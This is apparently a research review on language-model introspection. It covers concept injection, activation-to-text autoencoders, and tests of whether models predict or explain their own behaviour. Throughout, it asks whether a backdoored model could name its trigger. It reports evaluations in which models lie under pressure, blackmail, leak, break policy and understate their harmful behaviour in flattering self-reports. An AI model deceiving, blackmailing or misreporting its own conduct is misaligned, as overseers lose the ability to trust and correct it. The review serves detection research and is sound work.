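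A test of whether models can locate an injection supports a similar division. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected concepts at one of ten places in a text and asked three smaller models to pick the place or answer "none". Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, against 10% for guessing among the ten places, though the researchers had selected concepts that worked well. One group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which place it chose. When the researchers injected random patterns of the same size, accuracy fell below chance. The models were therefore not reacting to just any disturbance, although they never had to mention the concept.

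Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma was not using all of its ability to detect injected thoughts. When they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and detection with the right name rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Ordinary training teaches models to refuse certain requests and perhaps to deny having thoughts, which may be part of the reason naming rates are low.

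### What would settle it

A better behavioural test would combine controls that researchers have so far used separately. Researchers could stop the injection before the model answers, compare the results with those from several neutral questions, and score near misses apart from exact answers. If the model had partial access to the injected content, it should produce more near misses when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word.

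Researchers could run a more decisive test by changing the mechanism. They would inject "bread" but replace the activity of the evidence carriers with their activity from a "granite" trial. The model should then tend to say "granite" if it uses the detection mechanism to find the name, but "bread" if the name comes from a separate push towards the word. Thousands of evidence carriers each contribute a little, so this would be difficult and a failed attempt wouldn't show much. Singh and colleagues would also want evidence that the self-monitoring they require can be separated from the model's ordinary processing.

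### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to read the content from the model's activations instead of asking the model. Researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders for this in 2026. One adapted copy of a model turns a set of activations into a short English description, and another turns the description back into activations. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy closely reconstruct the original activations. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

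Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction doesn't show that the description is a correct explanation. They imagine a description in which one part lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and the other describes the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the second copy to find the right activations. If so, the part about bad news could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

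Testing that claim requires an intervention. In earlier work on Claude, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The swap showed that the representation affected the answer, which a description that merely mentioned Texas could not have established.

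The autoencoders' developers found that removing true statements from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. This suggests that the method rewards accuracy to some extent, but they tested only statements about the input text, not about the model's reasoning. They recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest for hidden goals and deception, which are the cases where people most want to use the tool.

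After a model reads "Quartz ledger:", an autoencoder's output might correctly include ledgers and agreement with the user. Researchers would still have to remove the phrase and see whether the agreement stopped to learn whether the phrase caused it.

### That, what and why

Knowing that something happened, knowing what it was, and knowing that it caused the output are three separate abilities. Several models can tell some of the time that something happened, though they may confuse an injection with an odd prompt. The best evidence that a model can identify what was injected comes from Gemma-3-27B, and it depends heavily on the wording. Few of these experiments test whether a model knows what caused its output, because their questions are about the model's state rather than why it did something.

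Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to this. He asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread before the answer, Claude Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say it, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have a similar effect, so the model was apparently consulting its earlier state.

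The model's claim therefore depended on a real internal state but was wrong about the cause. Lindsey had written "bread", and the injected concept played no part in producing it. The man who praised the earrings in the choice-blindness experiment made a similar mistake, but Lindsey had also injected a concept that the model could mistake for an intention.

### Why a stored trigger is harder to report

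An injected concept is active while the model answers, or has at least left traces in what the model stored. But a backdoor's trigger is in the weights, so unless the question contains "Quartz ledger:", there may be no unusual activity for the model to detect.

Even when the trigger phrase is present, a mechanism that detects abnormal activations might not respond to it. Injection pushes activations away from what the text would normally produce, whereas the backdoor's activations are normal for that text in that model. The model can also name an injected concept in one word, but to explain a trigger it must connect a phrase with a behaviour that isn't happening at the moment.

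In one condition, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept, when they had only injected the concept. With the explanatory document, the model distinguished injection trials from controls with 84% accuracy under this false account and 70% under the true one. It reported fine-tuning that had never taken place, so a poisoned model that says somebody has altered its weights might only be describing a temporary state.

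Researchers could bring the two kinds of experiment closer together by recording the activations that "Quartz ledger:" produces in a poisoned model and injecting them without the text. If the model named the phrase and said what it does, it would have recognised an active trigger and connected it with its payload. But a model asked about its backdoor in an ordinary conversation has to find the phrase without researchers activating the trigger first.

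## Does a model explain itself better than an outside observer could?

A report may depend on the right internal state and still contain nothing an outsider couldn't have guessed. Nisbett and Wilson proposed an observer test for people for this reason. The test should be easy to run on language models, since a second model can read exactly what the first one read. Yet *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) surveys experiments on models' reports about their own computation and lists only one with an independent observer of the visible output. That experiment concerned a sampling setting. Researchers studying models' behaviour and preferences have used outside observers more often, and their results depend a good deal on which observer they chose.

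### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own answers. One question quoted the beginning of a sentence and asked what the second character of the model's continuation would be. Others asked whether the next number it wrote would be even, or whether it would pick the option that makes more money. The researchers then gave the model the prompt alone in a separate conversation to see its actual answer. Before any training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning on 30,000 such questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

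The researchers created an observer by training a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More examples barely helped GPT-4o, whose accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

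In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself, so any memorised description of its old behaviour would have gone out of date. On prompts where its answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

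They suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its answer might internally compute the answer, then read off that character. Models can't compute a long text in one step, which would explain why they could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon an answer after the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%.

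If the explanation is right, this kind of self-knowledge would be useful in a poisoned model only after somebody had found the trigger. If asked how it would answer a question beginning "Quartz ledger:", the model could run the backdoor internally and report the result. It couldn't name the trigger this way, because the question wouldn't contain the phrase needed to run the backdoor.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model could outperform the observer in Binder's experiment without introspecting. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so a model's own habits are a better guide to its behavior than the other model's habits are. A fair comparison needs an observer nearly identical to the model it observes, so they compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started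 from.

The first experiment measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. It compared the probabilities the model gave to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it, and it asked the model which sentence was better. If a model consults its own knowledge when asked, its answers should track its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. A model's answers fit another model's probabilities significantly worse only when the other model was clearly unrelated. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no sign that models have special access to their own knowledge.

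This weakens the inference that a model is introspecting if it predicts itself better than an outside observer can. It doesn't overturn Binder's result, because nobody had trained these models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did badly before training. Song and colleagues' negative result on sampling temperature also came from models without special training. A stronger version of Binder's experiment would train both a model and its near-twin to predict the model's behavior. For a backdoor, the near-twin could be the unpoisoned model proposed as a control for Shen and colleagues' experiment.

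### Preferences that nobody could guess

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models something arbitrary to report, which makes their experiment more like one on triggers. They invented 100 characters and gave each random preferences about one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat, and each of five features, such as ceiling height, had a random weight between −100 and +100 that set how much he cared about it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices, without stating the weights.

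Researchers used each model's choices between new options to estimate the preferences it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature. The reported and learned preferences correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not seen the choices, gave answers that correlated with the same preferences at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge can't explain the result.

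However, the original models are weak observers. Anyone with Macbeth's 50 training choices could estimate his preferences with the same statistics the researchers used on the models. The experiment is incomplete under Binder's definition of introspection, under which the observer has the training data. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, because learning to make the choices might, as a side effect, have taught them to describe those choices correctly. Atkinson and colleagues later found that the machinery for choosing overlaps with the machinery for reporting. This makes it more likely that the choices and reports share a cause, but an outsider with the training data might still describe the preferences just as accurately.

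Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. The correlation also rose for new characters with no trained preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. But a model's ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would buy come from general knowledge, and a different model probably has similar ones. Without an outside model for comparison, this improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the reports of random preferences.

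In some cases the outsider doesn't need to be a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had labelled sentences according to the activations they produced in a model. Ji-An and colleagues had then shown the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Simple classifiers that received only the model's initial representation of the words, before any of its layers had processed them, did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so that they could no longer be inferred from a sentence's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label.

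### A theory of AI assistants in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), the largest observer test so far, examined how models behave under pressure or temptation. Six of its nine evaluations covered demographic bias in decisions such as loans, accuracy on exam questions, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points, using a forbidden tool, and lying under pressure. Two used a simulated airline help desk, where the model could break company policy or pass the customer to a human. The last tested for blackmail, leaks and letting somebody die when the model's goals were under threat.

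Six of the twelve entries were small and medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning. For every situation in an evaluation, the researchers measured how often the model showed the behaviour and asked it to predict that rate. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. For example, if a model gave in to users more often about law than about physics, a perfect forecaster would predict a higher rate for law. The researchers used one set of situations to choose the best wording for each question and another to calculate the scores.

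They then varied whom the question was about:

| What the models saw | Answers about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

A model given only a description of the situation gave almost no useful information about its own behaviour. Showing it the exact questions helped, but it did just as well when asked what capable AI agents in general would do. The difference between the two scores, +0.24 and +0.28, is within the margin of error.

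The +0.35 comes from averaging the answers of several models, which cancels out some of their individual mistakes, so a one-to-one comparison is fairer. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the correlation was 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If each model's answers had described that model in particular, the gap should have been much wider.

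Giving a model its own record didn't reveal any special insight either. When a model was shown its measured behaviour in other situations as examples, its predictions reached +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached +0.28. Simply using the average behaviour of the other models as the prediction worked best, at +0.53.

One result may reflect a little self-knowledge. When models could see the exact questions, their answers about themselves added a little information even after the researchers accounted for other models' average behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.12, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.20). But this could also come from reading the questions well, which an outsider can do too.

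### Flattery and scale

Asking a model about itself made its answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact questions. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted that models would understate their harmful behaviour, but they added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating.

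The average score was only +0.04 partly because models predicted their own behaviour too favourably. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a 0% chance of giving in to a user on every subject, so its answers could not show which subjects were riskier. Forcing models to choose which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour raised the average score to +0.22. The researchers also tried a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. They gave six of the models a list of behaviours and asked only how many the model would show, not which ones. The answers had no correlation with behaviour, which suggests that the poor predictions were not just due to concealment.

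Larger models' self-reports were not measurably more accurate. On the four evaluations where a comparison was possible, the three frontier models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a plausible range from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. When the models could see the exact questions, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32, but the frontier models' answers fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Any improvement in the frontier models seems to come from being better at predicting AI assistants in general.

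Blandfort and Pawar also followed Binder in fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The skill did not transfer broadly to other evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that fits Binder's positive result too. They think training can teach a model to report a property of its answer to a single prompt because the model computes that answer, but it never computes how often it lies across hundreds of situations, so it has no such number to report.

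Self-explanations can still be useful. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people and language models predicted how another model would answer a variation on a yes-or-no question it had already answered. Seeing the model's explanation of its first answer helped both groups. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points when a weaker model made the predictions and by about 15 when a stronger one did. But an explanation can help by listing facts that the model will probably rely on in its next answer, whether or not they produced the first. Hong and Roth compared these explanations with no explanation, so an explanation written by a different model might have helped as much.

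### Causes planted in the prompt

The experiment closest to the stocking study puts a known influence in the prompt and asks the model what its answer depended on. Unlike a shopper, a model can face the same choice again without the influence and with no memory of the first time.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer. They told each model to end its reply by naming any information its answer relied on, or by writing "none". They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model had not adopted the suggestion, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three of the repeats.

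The score was balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of case:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the suggestion or never does. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 (10%) and GPT-6.1-sol (17%), credited at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but also 65% of those that had not.

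Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models to do better. They kept each model's reasoning and answer but rewrote the final line. The new line named the information if removing it would have changed the answer, and said "none" otherwise. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. Balanced accuracy for user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86 in Qwen3-8B, and all four models ended between 0.85 and 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the final lines among the training examples, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.50, so its improvement did not come from learning the format alone.

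The remaining mistakes resemble those in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. When asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, with no suggestion from a user, the trained Qwen model answered Bobby Ewing all four times. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and wrote that it had relied on nothing. It also made the opposite mistake, crediting information that had made no difference. The researchers counted 142 errors of this second kind, and in 139 of them the model's answer agreed with the information.

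### How well could an outsider do?

An outsider could attribute the model's answer to the suggestion whenever the two match. On the trained models' answers, this rule scored between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model rarely gives somebody else's wrong answer by coincidence. Before training, most models' own statements were less accurate than that. In Nisbett and Wilson's studies, outsiders tended to make the same mistakes as the subjects, but here an outsider who had read the conversation could probably have corrected the model.

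The rule credits every answer that matches the suggestion, so it can't distinguish among those answers. On the same answers, training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77, so the trained model's reports reflected more than whether an answer matched the suggestion.

The model's advantage over an outside observer shrinks when the observer has more information. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from only the question and the suggested answer, whether a suggestion the model had adopted was influential. They scored it by how often it ranked an influential case above a non-influential one, where 0.50 is chance. The classifier scored 0.78, or 0.87 when it could also use the model's statement. With information about whether the suggestion was correct, it scored 0.91 without the statement, and the statement added only 0.03. Somebody who knew the right answer could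 thus work out most of what the model could tell them about its dependence on the suggestion, though a user asking a real question usually doesn't know it.

An outsider could also run the model again without the suggestion. A single extra answer obtained this way reproduced the researchers' labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this is somewhat optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to make the labels. The trained model's statement takes less computation, which counts in its favour under Song and colleagues' thick definition of introspection. Zhou and colleagues do not claim introspection, which they say would require showing a dependence that nobody could predict from the information in the prompt.

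How far the skill generalises also affects how useful it is for finding backdoors. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy improved by 0.24 when the answer appeared in a metadata tag and by 0.11 when it came from a user who claimed to be a professor, though the training had included neither. Accuracy hardly improved for notes in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the conversation. The model almost always followed one neutrally worded note but credited it in only 2% of the cases where it made a difference. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting search results, because it learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

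### Does the explanation draw on the cause?

A model that leaves a cue out of its explanation may still have used information about the cue while writing it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for this inside the model. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had concluded the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. The sentence made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

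The researchers kept the model's answer fixed and asked the model why it had chosen that answer. Changing the option named by the expert shifted the probabilities for the next word of the explanation. The researchers used this shift as a baseline to test whether editing the model's internal record of the expert's choice would produce part of the same shift.

A direction in the activations recorded which option the expert had named, explaining over 90% of the variation. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing this direction moved the explanation by about 0.28% of the yardstick, more than erasing a comparable random direction did. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels and found a direction by the same procedure, erasing that direction produced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the small effect therefore had little to do with which option the expert had named.

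A similar caution applies to copying activations from the moment of answering into the moment of explaining. This moved the explanation by 0.194 when the activations came from the original prompt, and by 0.189 when they came from a prompt in which the expert had named another option. Someone who measured only the first effect might have concluded that the explanation drew on the real cause.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test with one type of edit, but that edit was about three times as large as the one made with scrambled labels and twelve times as large as the random one. Its size could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that access to the cause is "not established" in these models, but doesn't claim that it is absent. The edits changed only one direction at one position in the text, and the explanation could have depended on the cause through other parts of the model's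 computation.

The scrambled-label control would be just as useful for a poisoned model. Suppose erasing the direction that detects "Quartz ledger:" stopped the model from naming its trigger. Researchers would then need to show that an edit of the same size, using a direction fitted to scrambled labels, does not have the same effect.

### What carries over to triggers

Models resemble one another in how often they flatter, lie or bend rules, so outsiders can predict a new model's behavior from the models they have seen. But no general theory of AI assistants would lead anyone to an arbitrary trigger like "Quartz ledger:", so a poisoned model that names it must have got the phrase from its own training in some way. Knowledge of how models generally behave accounts for most of Blandfort and Pawar's results, but it can't explain how a model names such a trigger.

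A fact can be peculiar to one model without that model being able to report it. For each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour other models could not predict:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements would allow. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, and reached about 0.97 on the airline evaluations. The models did not show much insight into their distinctive behaviour on the airline evaluations. Their predictions of when they would break airline policy scored only +0.11, even though they saw the opening of each case. The test was hard, though, with seven situations per model and long conversations to predict.

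To test whether a model can explain its own trigger better than an outside observer could, it isn't enough to compare it with an observer that knows only how AI models usually behave. A fair comparison needs an observer that has seen the same examples. Binder's second model met this condition, but Plunkett's original models did not.

The flattering bias may also be harder to avoid when asking about triggers. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking what AI agents in general would do, because models answer that question at least as accurately and with less denial. But a general question can't reveal a trigger specific to one poisoned model. Investigators have to ask that model about itself, and its payload is often something that models tend to deny.

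Applying Zhou and colleagues' training method to backdoors could provide a better test. The matching rule works so well because an outsider can see from a suggested answer how it would influence the model, but the trigger "Quartz ledger:" contains no answer. Researchers could train a poisoned model to report which ordinary suggestions and passages changed its answers, then give it questions beginning with either the trigger or the decoy "Quartz tally:". An outsider reading those prompts would have no reason to suspect one phrase more than the other. If the model credited the trigger but not the decoy, it would be reporting a dependence that nobody could predict from the prompt, which Zhou and colleagues say evidence of introspection would require. Researchers would still need to give the same test to an observer trained on the poisoned examples.

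## Where the comparison with people fails

Researchers who give observer tests to models have often adopted psychologists' conclusions as well as their methods. Lederman and Mahowald compared their models' wrong guesses to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior, and Šekrst and Geld cited choice blindness and split-brain patients as reasons for caution about machine explanations.

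The comparison combines two claims. The first is that people and models without access to the real cause of their behaviour both explain it using general ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. The second is that a correct explanation is evidence of access to the real cause only if an outsider couldn't have worked it out, since an invented explanation can sound convincing and even be right. The second claim could be true even if people and models produce their explanations in completely different ways. The first is less well supported, especially for backdoors.

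### No event to remember

Nisbett and Wilson's subjects could see the cause of their behavior, like the shoppers, or remember it, like the students with their word pairs, but they failed to connect it with what they had just done.

When someone asks a poisoned model about its trigger in an ordinary conversation, the question doesn't contain the trigger, and the model hasn't just done anything that needs explaining. The phrase appeared in many training examples that each changed the model's weights slightly, but the model doesn't remember those examples as events. It may still have memorised the text, as the leaks that Bullwinkel and colleagues collected show, but this would be like the way most people know that Lima is the capital of Peru without remembering when they learned it.

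Research on skills offers a closer human parallel. Wilson and Dunn describe people with amnesia who can learn complex movements although they may not remember practising them. In other experiments, students responded faster to items on a screen when the positions followed a repeating sequence, even if they showed no awareness of it. Some researchers dispute that such learning is really unconscious. Still, asking a model for its trigger is much more like asking these students to state the sequence than like asking shoppers about stockings.

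Another difference is that the shoppers explained a single choice, whereas a model naming its trigger has to identify part of a general rule about when it behaves in a certain way. The women who kept mood diaries for two months answered a question about a general pattern, and they did badly even though they had lived through every day of it. A model normally can't remember its earlier conversations, so it has even less of its own behaviour to draw on.

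A poisoned model's failure to name its trigger is therefore weaker evidence against introspection than a shopper's failure to mention an item's position. The model may have no way to retrieve the phrase, whereas the shopper could see where the item was. The models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment could reread the exact words that had influenced them, so it is more striking that most of them seldom said those words had done so.

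### A cause that nobody would think of

In Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people misidentify the cause of their behaviour when the real cause seems unlikely. An arbitrary trigger is an extreme case, because nothing about "Quartz ledger:" suggests a wrong answer about Peru. A model relying on general knowledge should therefore name something else. Some of the models' wrong explanations fit this prediction. Early in its training, Shen and colleagues' SUDO model named a fake weight-loss drug mentioned in the request as the cause, and models with the introspection adapter described passwords that belonged to other models.

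*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports a similar reliance on familiar ideas when a language model explained something other than itself. The model chose settings for a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and explained why each change should help. Its changes improved the outcome 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the hardware measurements. On one task, the model predicted that its changes would help by reducing cache misses, which occur when a processor can't find data in its fast memory. The program got slightly faster, but the rate of misses stayed at about 22.2%.

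The pattern reversed when the model tuned the training of a neural network, where the measurements show much more directly what is going wrong. Its explanations were right 90% of the time, and its changes helped 60% of the time. Chacón Sartori suggests that when the measurements were uninformative, the model relied on rules of thumb from its training data, which were good enough to choose a setting but not to explain the result. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is right, a model that has to name its trigger without seeing it is at a particular disadvantage, because it may have only rules of thumb to rely on.

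For the same reason, an exact correct answer is much stronger evidence against guessing than it would be from a person. Bayes' rule shows how much stronger:

odds of access after a right answer = odds before × P(right answer | access) ÷ P(right answer | guessing)

Suppose anyone with access to the real cause would name it half the time. If a shopper without access could guess the cause a fifth of the time, a right answer multiplies the odds of access by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. Someone picking two words at random from 10,000 common ones would say "Quartz ledger" once in 100 million attempts, so a right answer would multiply the odds by 50 million. Real guessers don't pick at random, and some tests allow many guesses, but even if 50 million is far too high, a right answer would still be stronger evidence than the shopper's. The difference is much smaller for a well-known trigger like SUDO.

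The calculation compares access only with guessing, which was the main alternative for the shoppers, but a poisoned model might also be reciting its training text. If access and recitation would each produce the phrase half the time, the ratio between them is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and a correct answer doesn't help us choose between them. An arbitrary trigger is hard to guess, which solves the problem that troubled Nisbett and Wilson, but it doesn't rule out recitation, which hardly arose in their experiments.

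### Copies, edits and rewards

The human experiments compared groups, so they rarely showed what had influenced any one person. With a model, researchers can ask the same question hundreds of times, with and without a phrase, and none of the runs affects the others. They can also change an internal state and ask again. Researchers can therefore measure what influenced an individual model, which answers part of Smith and Miller's objection. But the model still sees only one version of the question in any conversation, just as each student saw only one version of the Belgian teacher.

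Asking people to explain themselves can also change them. Wilson and Dunn review experiments in which people who analysed the reasons for their feelings became less satisfied with their choices and worse at predicting their own behaviour. They suggest that people think of a few plausible reasons, don't realise that these are incomplete, and adopt an attitude that fits them. Šekrst and Geld cite Fox and colleagues' analysis of 94 studies, which found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy at a task, but having to describe or explain one's thinking changed performance. With a model, researchers can question one copy and measure the behaviour of another, so the question can't affect the behaviour they measure.

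A bigger difference is that a model can be trained to explain itself, with thousands of attempts and rewards for the correct ones, whereas Maier's subjects had no such training. Wilson and Dunn describe a much milder way of improving self-knowledge, which Schultheiss and Brunstein tried in 1999. Participants heard a detailed description of a situation they were about to face, such as a competitive video game, and imagined how they would feel. Their stated motives then corresponded closely to their unconscious motives, as measured indirectly, while a control group's did not.

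Training can change how accurately models report the causes of their behavior far more than it can for people. Shen and colleagues used rewards to train models that almost never named their triggers to name them regularly, and Zhou and colleagues greatly improved models' reports of what had influenced their answers. A model's poor accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of what it could learn to report. But high accuracy afterwards doesn't show that the model has access to the cause, because the training rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. One of Maier's subjects correctly named the moving cord without any such training.

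### Self-image and assistant training

People often have reasons to see themselves favourably. Wilson and Dunn review evidence that slightly inflated beliefs about oneself can be useful. For example, men with HIV who were unrealistically optimistic about avoiding AIDS were more likely to exercise and practise safe sex. But many gaps in self-knowledge don't protect people's self-image. For instance, people's stated attitudes to fruit or insects can differ from indirect measures of those attitudes.

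A model's account of itself comes from the text it learned from and its training as an assistant. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked an older Gemini model to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one, unlike "traditional language models". In some answers it confused sampling temperature with body temperature. Šekrst and Geld cite research that tracked how models' language about themselves develops during training and concluded that models learn this vocabulary in training rather than deriving it from their internal states.

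People also learn from others how to talk about their minds. But we usually believe someone who says coriander tastes like soap to them because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, there is a long-standing connection between how things taste to people and what they say about the taste. Nobody has established such a connection for most of what models say about themselves.

The two biases can have similar results, as when models predict less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. But a developer can quickly change or even reverse a model's bias, which would be harder to do with most people's self-image. The introspection adapter made an ordinary Llama model report odd behaviours it didn't have, and Gemma reported injected thoughts far more often once researchers removed the direction associated with refusal.

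Neither bias explains why a model would name the wrong phrase. A model trained to present itself as safe might deny having a backdoor, or describe the payload in mild terms. But "Basalt ledger" is no more flattering than "Quartz ledger", so a model that names the wrong one has probably guessed or misremembered.

### What would count as self-knowledge in a machine?

Models have no single human standard to meet, because psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people know themselves. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people whose internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. Wilson and Dunn give the example of a partygoer who notices that they keep eating the clam dip and concludes that they must like it.

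Such an inference may uncover an attitude that was already there, which Wilson calls self-revelation, or create a false belief about one, which he calls self-fabrication. Most experiments on the theory have demonstrated fabrication, which is easier to arrange. In a 1966 experiment, Valins showed men pictures of scantily dressed women and played a recording that the men believed was their own heartbeat. The men concluded that they particularly liked the pictures they saw when the heartbeat sped up.

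Bem's theory, applied to a language model, would count a correct inference from the model's own outputs as ordinary self-knowledge. Comșa and Shanahan's temperature example would qualify if the model judged correctly. To infer its trigger this way, a poisoned model would need some record of its behaviour, such as a log of its past answers. Researchers could give it a false log, as Valins gave his subjects false heartbeat feedback. If the model then named a trigger that fit the false log, it would be fabricating, and its correct answers from real logs would show only that it could read them.

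Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, compares four accounts of how people know their own attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions. Three allow for introspection of attitudes. Carruthers defends the fourth, which holds that we learn about our own attitudes by applying to ourselves the ability we use to understand other people. On this view, people cannot observe their intentions directly and have to infer them from behaviour and sensory cues. People may still know themselves better than others do, because they have more evidence to interpret.

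Blandfort and Pawar's models described themselves much as they described AI agents in general, so they may have been interpreting themselves in this way, with few additional cues. Carruthers would presumably not call that introspection. Comșa and Shanahan modelled their thin definition of introspection on accounts of this kind, without taking a position on which account is right for people. They say self-interpretation could involve explaining one's recent conduct afterwards, simulating one's likely future actions, or a running inner monologue. Under their definition, a model that interpreted itself accurately could therefore count as introspecting, provided its report depended on the state it described. Carruthers, by contrast, uses the same process to argue that people don't introspect their attitudes.

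Self-simulation may explain Binder and colleagues' results. Singh and colleagues accept that it gives a model privileged access, because nobody can recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. But someone has to describe the situation to the model first, including the trigger, just as Schultheiss and Brunstein had to describe the video game before people could imagine how they would feel.

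Defenders of limited direct access think people can observe some of their mental states without inferring them. Nisbett and Wilson accepted this for current feelings and intentions, and Ericsson and Simon accepted it for whatever a person is attending to. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues that suggests how access could be real but incomplete. The experiment combined choice blindness with a brain–computer interface, and people's reports reflected both internal evidence of their decision and the feedback they received. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak, and people could be very confident in wrong reports.

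On this view, a machine's report would have to change with its internal state even when everything visible to an outsider stayed the same. Lindsey tried to show this by injecting concepts. Rebouillat's result also suggests a test for triggers. Researchers could falsely tell a poisoned model that its trigger is "Copper kettle:" and see how readily it agrees. If the model has even weak evidence about its real trigger, it should be swayed less than an unpoisoned model. But a model that had only memorised its training text might also be swayed less.

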